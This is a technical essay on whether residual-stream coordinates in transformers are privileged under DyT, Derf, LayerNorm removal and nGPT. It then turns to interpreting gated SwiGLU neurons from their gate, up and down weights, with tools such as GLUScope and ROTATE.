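An example with two coordinates and α = 1 shows that no matrix applied after tanh can undo a 45-degree rotation applied before it. Without the rotation, tanh turns (2, 0) into (0.96, 0), (0, 2) into (0, 0.96) and their sum (2, 2) into (0.96, 0.96), so the third output is the sum of the first two. The rotation turns the inputs into (1.41, 1.41), (−1.41, 1.41) and (0, 2.83), and tanh then gives (0.89, 0.89), (−0.89, 0.89) and (0, 0.99). The first two of these outputs add up to (0, 1.78). A matrix that restored the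 original outputs would have to send both (0, 1.78) and (0, 0.99) to (0.96, 0.96). This is impossible because the first vector is about 1.8 times the second, and any matrix preserves that ratio.

Reordering the coordinates is harmless, and so is flipping the sign of any of them, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and the next matrix can flip the sign back. These signed permutations are the only rotations that the next matrix can undo, provided the layers use every coordinate. The general proof uses the fact that tanh curves along different directions are linearly independent, so no combination of curves along new axes can reproduce a curve along an old axis.

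Sweeney found the same restriction to signed permutations for RMSNorm with explicit gains, but there it disappears when the gains are folded. With DyT, the restriction belongs to the function the model computes. The residual coordinates therefore have architectural privilege, like those of models with output norms, even if all the gains are equal.

Derf allows fewer sign flips. Suppose α = 1 and s = 0.5. An input of 1 gives erf(1.5) = 0.97, but an input of −1 gives erf(−0.5) = −0.52. If we flip the sign of one coordinate, the next matrix would have to turn erf(−x + 0.5) back into erf(x + 0.5). To match the two for very large positive and negative x, we must multiply by −1 and add nothing, but at x = 0 this gives −0.52 instead of 0.52. Flipping all coordinates together works if we also flip the sign of s in every layer. Derf therefore allows permutations and one joint sign flip, the same as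 LayerNorm with explicit gains.

The signs are restricted because all coordinates share the shift s. If each coordinate had its own shift, we could flip the signs of the coordinate and its shift together. Chen and colleagues tried separate shifts with three curves, including erf, and accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points. They kept the shared shift because it is simpler.

### Which features the axes favour

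The symmetry argument shows that the axes are special, but not what a model will represent along them. Tanh preserves more of a strong feature's strength when the feature is spread over more coordinates. With α = 1, a feature of strength 2 that lies on one axis becomes (0.96, 0), with length 0.96, while one at 45 degrees becomes (0.89, 0.89), with length 1.26. A feature of strength 20 comes out with length 1 if it lies on one axis, and 19.4 if it is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates.

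Adam and per-coordinate gains can produce outlier coordinates with very large values, but DyT limits how much information about their exact size reaches the next layer. Larger weights can restore the strength of such a signal, but not the difference between 10 and 100 once tanh has mapped both to 1.

Keeping a strong feature on its own axis also reduces its interference with other features. Suppose a weak feature of strength 0.2 is added at right angles to the same feature of strength 2. If each has its own axis, the weak feature changes the output by 0.197, almost its full strength. If both lie at 45 degrees to the axes, the strong feature pushes both coordinates towards the flat parts of tanh, and the weak feature changes the output by only 0.043. With RMSNorm, a strong feature shrinks all the others equally in any basis.

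A feature that only has to be present or absent loses little by lying on a single axis, but one whose exact strength matters is better spread across several. Large features will therefore not necessarily align with special axes, and a DyT model could have fewer outliers than a model whose function has no special axes. This is consistent with the DyT model of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, where the peak activation was only 153.

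The layers' input vectors could even have unusually low kurtosis. When most values are on the flat parts of the curve, as in Abouzeid's Derf model with Muon, the outputs before the gains are mostly close to 1 or −1. If the two signs are about equally common, the kurtosis is close to its minimum of 1, and a test for heavy tails alone would not detect this kind of privileged basis.

All these effects shrink when α or the activations are small, because tanh is then close to linear, and the layer would not privilege the axes if tanh were exactly linear. *LENS* (Liu, Ullah and Kumar, 2026) uses the approximation tanh(z) ≈ z − z³/3, in which only the cubic term is nonlinear. With α = 0.05, the starting value for most layers of the largest Llama models, the output for (2, 0) is only 0.17% shorter than the output for the rotated vector. With α = 1, it is 23% shorter.

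Trained models don't necessarily stay in the straight part of the tanh curve. In image models, α followed the inverse of the activations' typical size during training, so a small α may only mean that the activations are large. In Verma's models trained on 1 million tokens, 49% of the αx values exceeded 2 in absolute value, where tanh gives less than half of what a straight line would. With 118 million tokens, the share was 23%, which is still too many to ignore, though Verma describes this case as nearly linear. Similar counts for the large Llama models would show how strongly their axes are privileged in practice. Jeong and colleagues measured a far lower equivariance error for tanh than for ReLU, but it was not zero.

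### How DyT relates to RMSNorm

Stollenwerk (2025), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, derives DyT from RMSNorm. Let x have d coordinates and length |x|, so that RMSNorm without gains gives yᵢ = √d × xᵢ ÷ |x|. The derivative of one output with respect to its own input is

dyᵢ/dxᵢ = (√d ÷ |x|) × (1 − yᵢ² ÷ d)

The derivation omits the effect of each coordinate on the other outputs and replaces |x| with a constant, 1/α. (The paper prints this constant as 1/√α, but the paper's solution requires 1/α.) The equation then involves only one coordinate, and its solution is yᵢ = √d × tanh(αxᵢ), which is DyT up to a constant factor that the gains can absorb.

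Treating |x| as constant is inconsistent, because |x| grows when xᵢ does. Stollenwerk avoids this by separating xᵢ from the other coordinates before approximating anything:

yᵢ = √d × xᵢ ÷ √(sum of the other coordinates' squares + xᵢ²)

Replacing only the sum over the other coordinates with a constant b gives a different curve, √d × x ÷ √(b + x²), which Stollenwerk calls the Dynamic Inverse Square Root Unit (DyISRU). It levels off more slowly than tanh. In a simulation with 100 random coordinates, one of which grew step by step, DyISRU matched RMSNorm's output for the large coordinate with an average error below 0.01, compared with 0.33 for tanh.

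Stollenwerk didn't train any networks, but the search by Chen and colleagues included the same curve. With it, image classification accuracy was 82.3%, the same as with LayerNorm and slightly lower than with tanh or erf. A closer imitation of normalization is evidently not a better replacement for it.

DyISRU has the same symmetries as DyT because it is also an odd nonlinear function. Both derivations lose rotational symmetry when they replace the vector's length, which all coordinates share, with a constant, because each output then depends on the vector's position relative to the axes.

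Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, point out that DyT bounds each layer's input but still lets the residual stream grow from layer to layer. Their method, BHyT, divides the vector by a measure of its size before applying tanh, which keeps most values in the nearly linear part of the curve. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained 1.6% faster with BHyT than with RMSNorm. Because BHyT keeps the tanh, it is still symmetric only under signed permutations of the axes, not all rotations, but its axes should matter less than those of a DyT model with many values on the flat parts of the curve.

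### Removing LayerNorm from a trained model

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed normalization from GPT-2 models that had already been trained with it. LayerNorm's only nonlinear step is dividing by each token's standard deviation. They replaced that standard deviation with a constant, its average over many tokens, which leaves a linear map and a fixed offset. Replacing it everywhere at once ruined the model, so they removed one normalization at a time and fine-tuned after each removal. They also added a loss term that penalized differences between tokens' standard deviations.

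This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, with 300 to 800 steps of fine-tuning. On text like GPT-2's training data, the loss was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than in control models that had the same fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. The largest model also gave extremely overconfident predictions on a few unusual sequences.

This has the opposite effect on the residual basis from DyT. Every layer now reads the stream through a linear map, so we can apply any invertible matrix to the stream and undo it in the next matrices. These include the stretches and shears that RMSNorm rules out.

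| Operation before each layer reads the stream | Changes of residual coordinates that preserve the function |
|---|---|
| Constant linear map (GPT-2 without LayerNorm) | any invertible matrix |
| RMSNorm with folded gains | rotations, and rescaling the whole stream |
| DyT | signed permutations, and rescaling the whole stream |
| Derf | permutations, flipping all signs together, and rescaling the whole stream |

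(Rescaling the stream in a DyT or Derf model means dividing every α by the same factor.)

Fine-tuning starts from the old coordinates, so these GPT-2 models may still have outliers along the axes, even though the last part of their function that favored those axes is gone.

### Interpretability without normalization

Removing LayerNorm makes direct logit attribution, a common method, exact. The method estimates how much a part of the model, such as an attention head, contributes to the logits by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix. With LayerNorm, the estimate is only approximate because removing the head would also change the divisor in the final normalization. In GPT-2 Small, the estimates for attention heads differed from the true effects by 49% on average, compared with zero in the model without LayerNorm.

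DyT wouldn't bring the same benefit, because tanh is nonlinear. Suppose a residual coordinate is 2 before the final layer, a head contributed 1 of that, and α = 1. Removing the head lowers tanh from 0.96 to 0.76, a change of 0.20, but estimating the change from the slope of tanh at 2 gives 0.07. Baroni and colleagues also note that DyT's nonlinearity affects interpretability.

Another method, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation in one prompt with the corresponding activation from another. It didn't become more accurate without LayerNorm, so its errors must come mostly from other nonlinear steps, such as attention and the feed-forward layers.

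The experiment also showed what some neurons do. GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons" in its last feed-forward layer, which have large output weights but affect all the logits about equally. They make the model's predictions more or less certain by changing the divisor in the final LayerNorm, so looking only at which tokens they promote would miss their function. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three of these neurons with their averages, the loss rose in the original model but didn't change in the one without LayerNorm, which was also more overconfident.

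The clearest use of DyT in interpretability so far is to simplify a calculation. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon et al., 2025) studies how features in one SAE affect features in a later SAE. One of its methods, the Jacobian SAE, penalizes the number and strength of these connections during training, which requires the derivative of each later feature with respect to each earlier one. LayerNorm makes this calculation computationally demanding because every coordinate affects every other through the divisor, whereas with DyT each coordinate affects only itself.

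Fillingham and colleagues fine-tuned a toy model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare, to use DyT in place of LayerNorm. Their version gives each coordinate its own α, which also allows the coordinates to be rescaled separately. They scored each pair of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how far the model's predictions changed as they cut the weaker connections. Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5% better than ordinary top-k SAEs across all the feed-forward layers combined, but worse in the first and last layers. The experiment compared types of SAE, so its results don't show whether DyT makes a model easier to interpret.

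Nobody seems to have tested whether single residual coordinates in a DyT model are more meaningful than random directions, or than the coordinates of a matching RMSNorm model. Comparing kurtosis before and after a random rotation would be an easy first step. The test would need to include models trained with an optimizer that doesn't favour the coordinate axes, to separate the effect of DyT from that of Adam.

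## nGPT, which keeps every vector on a sphere

Unlike Dynamic Tanh, which does not use a vector's length, the normalized transformer, or nGPT (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024), keeps each residual vector at length 1. It does the same for each weight vector that reads from or writes to the residual stream, so all these vectors lie on a sphere. nGPT also learns a separate step size for each residual coordinate, which gives these coordinates architectural privilege even though a sphere has no special axes.

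### One layer of nGPT

A token enters the first layer as its embedding h, which has length 1. Attention reads h directly, with no normalization in front of it. The model divides the attention layer's output by its length, which gives another point on the sphere, h_A. It then moves h part of the way towards that point and normalizes again:

h ← Norm(h + α_A ⊙ (h_A − h))

Norm divides a vector by its length and has no gains. The feed-forward layer updates the vector the same way as attention, with its own output h_M and step sizes α_M. If a coordinate has a step size of 0.2, its new value before the final division is 80% of the old value plus 20% of the proposed one. In a trained model with 0.5 billion parameters, the average step size was 0.25 for attention and 0.37 for the feed-forward layers.

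After each training step, nGPT rescales to length 1 every weight vector that has one entry per residual coordinate. These include the embeddings, the unembedding vectors and each neuron's gate, up and down weights. The dot product of such a vector with h is the cosine of the angle between them, so it can't exceed 1. That would limit the model too much, for example by preventing confident predictions, so nGPT adds learned scaling vectors. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, restate the equations with the same shapes:

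| Vector | Number of entries | What it multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| α_A and α_M | one per residual coordinate | the move towards the layer's proposal |
| s_qk | one per query and key coordinate in a head | normalized queries and keys |
| s_ν | one per neuron | gate inputs |
| s_u | one per neuron | up inputs |
| s_z | one per vocabulary item | logits |

Only the step sizes α_A and α_M act on the residual coordinates. The other vectors act after a matrix has multiplied the stream, and by then any rotation of the stream has cancelled out.

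### Why the step sizes privilege the axes

A rotation preserves length, so it commutes with Norm and leaves every rotated weight vector at length 1, as nGPT requires. Without the step sizes, the weights could absorb any rotation of the stream, as they can in a pre-norm model with folded gains.

Before the final division, the update is (1 − α) ⊙ h + α ⊙ h_A. The second term resembles an output norm, whose gains no later matrix can absorb. The first term scales the skip path, which carries the old state forward and has no matrix. Sweeney's argument about explicit gains therefore applies to the step sizes too. If no two coordinates have the same step size in every update, the only rotations that nGPT allows are signed permutations.

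Suppose h = (1, 0), the layer proposes (0, 1), and the step sizes are 0.4 and 0.2. The update gives (0.6, 0.2), which normalizes to (0.95, 0.32). Rotating this by 45 degrees counterclockwise gives (0.45, 0.89). If we instead rotate both vectors first, h is (0.71, 0.71) and the proposal is (−0.71, 0.71). The same step sizes then give (0.14, 0.71), which normalizes to (0.20, 0.98).

Changing the step sizes in the rotated coordinates can't fix this for every input. There, the state and the proposal differ only in the first coordinate, where a step of 0.25 gives the right answer. If the state and the proposal are swapped, the right step is 0.33. With a single step size of 0.3 for both coordinates, rotating before or after the update gives the same result, (0.37, 0.93).

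Because of the skip path, a negative step size also isn't exactly equivalent to a positive one. Loshchilov and colleagues argue in an appendix that it is, since the output weights for that coordinate can change sign too. But with a step of 0.2, the new value is 0.8h + 0.2h_A, while with a step of −0.2 and flipped output weights, it is 1.2h + 0.2h_A. Their runs with and without the sign constraint still gave the same results.

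Using one shared step size for each update would restore all rotations, and it seems to hurt performance very little. When Loshchilov and colleagues tried this in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, validation loss rose by 0.22%, while average accuracy on five benchmarks went from 54.4% to 54.9%. The shared step size for attention averaged 0.30 across layers, compared with 0.22 for the separate ones in the same set of runs. This suggests that the separate step sizes differ noticeably between coordinates, though we can't tell by how much from an average.

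Unequal step sizes could lead a model to use particular axes. Ignoring the rescaling that all coordinates share, a coordinate with a step size of 0.1 keeps 35% of its original value over ten updates, while one with a step size of 0.5 keeps 0.1%. Information that only late layers need would therefore survive better in coordinates with small step sizes. Whether trained models arrange their features this way is an open question.

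### The neurons

With n residual coordinates, the value of an nGPT neuron is

SiLU(s_ν × √n × (g · x)) × s_u × (u · x)

where the gate weights g and up weights u have length 1. After training, we can multiply the scaling factors into g and u, and the result is an ordinary SwiGLU layer. The scalings therefore don't change what the function allows. Its neurons are still privileged, with an arbitrary order, sign and scale.

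The way nGPT stores the layer removes most of the freedom to rescale neurons. Each neuron's down-weight vector must have length 1, so a neuron with an activation of 2 always adds a vector of length 2 to the layer's output. Raw activations in the same layer are therefore comparable without the correction for down-weight length that Llama models need. Doubling s_u for every neuron at once still doesn't change the function, because normalizing the layer's output removes the common factor. Each neuron's sign also remains arbitrary.

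The factor √n keeps the gate nonlinear. Two random unit vectors with 1,024 coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.025 in absolute value. For inputs that small, SiLU(z) is almost exactly z/2, so without the factor the layer would be nearly bilinear. Multiplying by √1,024 = 32 raises the typical gate input to 0.8. A large s_ν would make the gate behave more like ReLU, and a small one would bring the layer closer to bilinear. Fixing s_ν and s_u at 1 for all neurons raised the validation loss by only 0.05%. In that version, a neuron's value depends only on the angles that its gate and up weights make with the input.

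### Training speed, then and now

In 2024, nGPT's main selling point was training speed. With 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, it matched the baseline's loss with about a quarter of the training tokens at a context length of 1,000, a tenth at 4,000 and a twentieth at 8,000. Each training step took 80% longer at a context length of 4,000 and 60% longer at 8,000, partly because the code was not yet optimized.

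A good part of that lead came from a weak baseline. Both models stored their matrices in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. In the notes to their public reimplementation, Loshchilov and colleagues say that this format affected nGPT only moderately but greatly degraded the baseline. JoeLi12345 (2025) used 32-bit storage in an open-source reproduction, also called *nGPT*. Its nGPT results closely matched the original ones, but its baseline was better, and the speedup shrank to 1.5 to 2 times at a context length of 1,000 and about 4 times at 4,000. These runs were about half as long as the longest original ones, which also reduces the speedup somewhat.

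*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) introduces anGPT, which replaces most of nGPT's normalizations with multiplication by constants, and compares it with a stronger baseline that normalizes queries and keys. anGPT converged 40% faster than this baseline and did at least as well as nGPT, so nGPT's lead over the baseline was probably no larger. anGPT also changes which weight vectors have limited length. In the matrices that write to the residual stream, it limits the length of the weight vector for each residual coordinate. A rotation that mixes these coordinates can break those limits, but not nGPT's constraint.

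Two 2026 papers deal with training such models at different sizes. Shigida and colleagues found that nGPT's best learning rate shifts with the model's width and the length of training. They corrected for this by adjusting learning rates and initial values, which doesn't change the architecture's symmetries. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* keeps the norm of each whole weight matrix constant, rather than the norm of each vector. Rotating the stream preserves the matrix norm too.

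Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) ran the largest published comparison in *Training nGPT*, using mixture-of-experts models that combine attention with Mamba-2 layers, another way of passing information between tokens. At 30 billion parameters, with 3.2 billion active per token, nGPT reached the baseline's validation loss with about half the training tokens. The step sizes still have one entry per residual coordinate, and the optimizer is a variant of Adam, so both the architecture and the training continue to favour the stored axes.

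It is unclear how much of that saving comes from the sphere, because the new recipe also changes the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) compared nGPT with a standard model of the same size using an older recipe, and found similar training losses after about 500 billion tokens, halfway through the planned run. nGPT tends to start slowly and gain later, so the comparison may understate its advantage, but the recipe probably still accounts for a substantial share of the saving.

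Most of Loshchilov and Ginsburg's runs used ungated squared ReLU neurons, to match the baseline. Switching to SwiGLU lowered the training loss at all six model sizes, by an amount that grew from 0.4% in the smallest model to 1.0% in the largest. They recommend SwiGLU as the default for nGPT, although it slows training by up to 5%.

### Outliers and interpretability

No one appears to have published a measurement of kurtosis in an nGPT model, a count of its outlier coordinates or a study of what its neurons respond to. Fixing the length of every vector doesn't rule out outlier coordinates, because a vector with a single coordinate of 1 and zeros elsewhere lies on the sphere. It doesn't constrain kurtosis either, since kurtosis doesn't depend on a vector's length.

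The design does limit how fast an outlier can grow. Suppose the stream has 1,024 coordinates of similar size, about 0.03 each, and a layer's proposal lies entirely along one axis. With a step size of 0.3, that coordinate rises to about 0.3 while the others shrink to 0.022, making it about 14 times larger. A single feed-forward layer in Llama 2 7B can write values thousands of times the median. nGPT would need many layers pushing the same way to produce a comparable outlier, unless that coordinate had an unusually large step size.

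The closest evidence on outliers comes from four-bit training. Standard models usually need their activations rotated during this training to spread out the outliers, but nGPT trained well without the rotation. In models with 1.2 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, four-bit training raised nGPT's loss from 1.46 to 1.50, and the standard model's from 1.47 to 1.52 even with the rotation.

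*Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* attributes nGPT's tolerance of four-bit rounding to how its dot products add up, rather than to an absence of outliers. In a pair of 3.6-billion-parameter models, rounding the individual weights and activations to four bits caused about the same relative error in nGPT as in the standard model. The models differed only once the products of weights and activations were summed into a dot product, where nGPT's ratio of signal to rounding noise was more than five times higher. Its products tended very slightly to rise and fall together, so the sum grew while the rounding errors mostly cancelled.

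The paper attributes this to nGPT being unable to rely on a few very large coordinates. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't repeat the measurement after a random rotation. Rotating both vectors changes the coordinate-wise products without changing their sum, the dot product, so this control would show whether the stored axes matter.

Other published statistics can't detect a privileged basis. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) reports that nGPT spreads its feed-forward activity more evenly over the available dimensions than GPT-2 does. The measures come from the spectrum of the activations, which doesn't change when the hidden vector is rotated, so they would be the same if a random rotation mixed the neurons together. Loshchilov and colleagues found lower condition numbers for the embeddings and attention matrices in nGPT, but rotation doesn't change condition numbers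 either.

A direct test could use the model JoeLi12345 has released, which was trained on 200 billion tokens, instead of a new training run. An afternoon would be enough to measure the model's step sizes and the kurtosis of its residual stream before and after a random rotation. Separating the effect of the step sizes from that of Adam would take more work, because it requires training a second model with shared step sizes.

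## Reading one gated neuron from its three weight vectors

In every design so far, the feed-forward neurons stay privileged whatever happens to the residual axes, so it is reasonable to study single neurons. The usual method is to look at the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. This works well for an ungated ReLU neuron, which writes nothing when inactive. But a gated neuron's activation is a product of two readings, and the texts with the largest products show only part of what the neuron does.

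### Four sign combinations

The gate input and the up input can each be positive or negative. The last column shows the value of a SwiGLU neuron when the gate input has magnitude 2 and the up input has magnitude 3.

| Gate input | Up input | Effect on the residual stream | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | adds the down weights, possibly many times over | 5.28 |
| positive | negative | subtracts the down weights, possibly many times over | −5.28 |
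| negative | positive | subtracts a little of the down weights | −0.72 |
| negative | negative | adds a little of the down weights | 0.72 |

The last two rows exist because SiLU is slightly negative for negative inputs. It never falls below −0.28, so a neuron with a closed gate (a gate input of zero or less) would need an up input with a magnitude of about 19 to match the 5.28 in the first row. GELU never falls below −0.17. In a ReGLU model, a neuron with a closed gate writes nothing.

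A list of a neuron's highest activations therefore comes almost entirely from the first row, and a list of its lowest from the second. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out that earlier tools for browsing neurons assume an ungated activation function and miss the remaining cases.

In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) examined ten gated models and found that 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a given token. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) found a small group of neurons whose negative inputs to the activation function help with grammar. Disabling them hurt syntax in particular, while a control with the same effect on perplexity did more damage on other benchmarks.

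Closing the gate reverses the sign of a neuron's output. If the neuron's up and down weights point the same way, it writes to the same direction it reads from. In the example, an open gate then strengthens that direction by adding 5.28 times the down weights, while a closed gate weakens it by subtracting 0.72 times the down weights.

Each such subtraction is small, but they add up. In the middle layers of the ten models, 53% to 91% of neurons have up and down weights that point at least slightly the same way. Dam and Gopalakrishnan calculated that the next feed-forward layer removes 15% to 46% of a direction written into the residual stream, averaged over directions. The effect varies widely between directions, and the layer amplifies some of them.

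To check that closed gates cause this, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually reducing the negative part of SiLU to zero. The average contraction fell to 2%, compared with 29% in a control that kept SiLU unchanged. The loss ended 0.165 higher than in the control, so the trained model relied on its closed gates. Models with 51 million parameters, trained from scratch without the negative part, did as well as ordinary ones.

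### Six classes of neuron

A neuron's weights alone indicate whether it tends to strengthen or weaken what it reads. A year before releasing GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze classified every neuron in 12 models by the cosine similarities between its three weight vectors, using a threshold of 0.5. The shares below are for OLMo-7B, which has 352,256 neurons.

| Class | Up–down cosine | Gate–down cosine, ignoring sign | What the neuron does when its gate is open | Share |
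|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | strengthens a direction that both the gate and up weights read | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | strengthens the direction the up weights read, if the gate's own condition holds | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | writes along or against the gate's direction, in proportion to the up input | 6.8% |
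| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | writes a direction that neither vector reads strongly | 54.6% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | weakens the direction the up weights read, if the gate's own condition holds | 3.5% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | weakens a direction that both vectors read | 0.2% |

The sign of the gate–down cosine is uninformative by itself, because flipping the signs of both the up and down weights reverses it without changing the model. The up–down cosine doesn't change under this flip, so the distinction between enrichment and depletion doesn't depend on the sign convention.

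The boundaries between classes are less firm than their names suggest. One neuron in the conditional depletion class has a gate–down cosine of −0.4992, and would have counted as a depletion neuron at −0.5001. The threshold is also very high, so a neuron with an up–down cosine of 0.3 counts as "orthogonal". Its up and down weights are still much more aligned than two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, whose cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.01.

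Conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers in all the models. In the Llama model, the five classes other than orthogonal output make up 25% of all neurons but up to 50% in layers 7 to 11, and over 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The median up–down cosine peaks in the same layers and drops below zero towards the end. Most late neurons therefore tend to weaken what they read, though few do so strongly enough to fall into the depletion classes.

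Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons help recall facts by adding related information to a word. One neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B activates on "Ireland", and that token scores highly for all three of the neuron's weight vectors. Gerstner and Schütze haven't tested the idea by removing such neurons.

The term "enrichment" also applies only when the neuron's gate is open. In OLMo-7B, neurons with a higher up–down cosine have open gates less often. Together with Dam and Gopalakrishnan's result, this means that on most tokens a typical enrichment neuron slightly weakens the direction it strengthens when its gate is open.

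### Double checking

In most neurons, the gate and up weights are nearly perpendicular, but they can still detect the same concept, because two perpendicular vectors can both be close to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1), so if a concept lies along (1, 1), both readings rise when it is present. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking.

Different gate and up weights let the neuron respond more selectively. If both were (1, 0), the neuron could activate strongly for any input with a positive first coordinate, which is half the plane. With gate weights (1, 0) and up weights (0, 1), a strong positive activation requires both coordinates to be positive, which is a quarter of the plane.

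Neuron 4180 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B, for example, has a gate–up cosine of −0.03. Multiplying each of its weight vectors by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. "Here" and "therein" score highly for the gate weights, "here" and "in" for the up weights, and "there" for the down weights. Both reading vectors seem to detect contexts where an expression of place is likely to come next, and the neuron then promotes "there". Its largest activation, 14.41, comes after "here or", where the next word is "there".

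The classification puts this neuron under orthogonal output because its down weights have a cosine of 0.07 with the up weights and −0.41 with the gate weights. But a person would say "here" and "there" are closely related, so a low cosine between two weight vectors is weak evidence that their meanings are unrelated.

A neuron is nearly bilinear when its gate input is large, so we can combine its two reading vectors into one. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) use the sum of the gate and up weights as the direction that triggers large positive activations, and their difference as the direction that triggers large negative ones. They treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation. In the double-checking example, the sum is (1, 1), which is the concept itself.

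The sum of a neuron's gate and up weight vectors depends on the length of the up vector, which is arbitrary in a SwiGLU layer. Scaling both vectors to length 1 before adding them removes this dependence. For inputs of a given length, the product of the input's dot products with the gate and up vectors is largest along the sum of the scaled vectors, whatever their original lengths.

### One neuron in GLUScope

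GLUScope sorts a neuron's activations by sign combination. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and, for every neuron, counted how often each combination occurred and saved the 16 strongest examples of each.

For example, neuron 9634 in the last layer has down weights that point towards "again", and gate and up weights that both point away from it. On 67.7% of tokens, its gate input is positive and its up input is negative, although with a gate–up cosine of 0.72 we might expect the two inputs to have the same sign and the activation to be positive most of the time. On these tokens the neuron suppresses "again", and in the strongest examples the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

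The examples have no obvious pattern when both inputs are positive. The combination of two negative inputs makes the most sense, and it occurs on 17% of tokens. Both readings then indicate that "again" is already a candidate for the next token, and the neuron promotes it a little more. The examples include "once", as in "once again".

These activations never exceed 1.58, while the neuron's activations reach 3.48 when both inputs are positive and −5.12 in the most common combination. A list of its highest and lowest activations would not have shown the one clear connection to "again". The evidence is limited because this is a single hand-picked neuron and the tool doesn't measure how much the small activations change the model's predictions. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, Gerstner and colleagues have since found that neurons that weaken what they read can have a strong effect when their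 gate values are negative.

The signs of this neuron's up and down weights are a convention. When Gerstner and Schütze first described the neuron in 2025, both signs were reversed, and its extremes were 5.12 and −3.48.

### Several concepts in one weight vector

The readings so far give each weight vector a single meaning. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) propose splitting each vector into parts with separate meanings. Their method, ROTATE, needs only the model's weights, not any text.

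ROTATE multiplies a weight vector w by the unembedding matrix and computes the kurtosis of the resulting token scores. A high value means that a few tokens have extreme scores. This kurtosis doesn't test for a privileged basis, because it is computed over tokens instead of coordinates, and rotating the residual stream doesn't change the token scores.

Avrahamy and colleagues chose kurtosis as their measure because it tends to be high for neurons with one clear meaning. They compared random neurons with neurons from the same layers that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

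The method then searches for a direction v near w with a higher kurtosis, by minimizing

−λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first part pushes v toward high kurtosis, and the second, the cosine term, keeps v close to the original vector w. The constant λ sets the balance between them. ROTATE produces v by reflecting w, which preserves its length. Since some reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, nothing but the cosine term keeps v close to w.

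Each v is called a vocabulary channel. After finding one, ROTATE masks the tokens that stand out in it, so that the next search finds a different one. Avrahamy and colleagues repeated this 50 times for each weight vector, and the channels together reconstructed the vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95. They chose the number 50, so it doesn't measure how many concepts a neuron contains.

They tested the channels of the gate weights on 100 random neurons from each of four layers. In the first test, a language model wrote texts that matched a channel's description and texts that didn't, and the channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more. In the second, a language model was given a text that activated the neuron and had to pick the right channel's description out of five, so chance accuracy was 0.20. For comparison, they split the weight vectors using features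 from existing SAEs.

| Model and layer | Channels that passed: ROTATE | Channels that passed: best SAE method | Correct picks: ROTATE | Correct picks: best SAE method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

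ROTATE performed best throughout, though more than half of its channels failed the first test in Gemma. Random channels passed 17% to 25% of the time.

Removing a channel from the gate weights brought the activation close to zero on texts assigned to that channel and hardly changed it on others. This result is partly built into the test, because Avrahamy and colleagues assigned each text to the channel it overlapped most, and removing a channel takes away that overlap. They also removed channels from the down weights and prompted the model to put the remaining vector into words. The removed channel's tokens became 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more frequent.

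The channels also make better descriptions of whole neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues combined them into two descriptions for each of 150 Llama neurons, one for positive activations and one for negative. A language model judged which of two descriptions better explained why a text activated the neuron. For texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, ROTATE's descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons against descriptions built from the highest activations. On the top 100 texts, they nearly tied with those from a simpler method that combines activating texts with token scores. Descriptions based on the highest activations evidently fit those activations well and moderate ones poorly. But two descriptions can't separate four sign combinations, so even ROTATE's could miss behaviour like that of the "again" neuron when its gate is closed.

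### Is a neuron one unit?

There is good evidence that trained models use neurons as units. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons in transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate a feed-forward layer using a few active features at a time. A transcoder's training objective does not refer to the layer's individual neurons, yet many features had input and output weights that closely matched those of a single neuron. Such features made up 58% to 83% of all feature activations in the late layers of Gemma 3 models but were rare in early layers.

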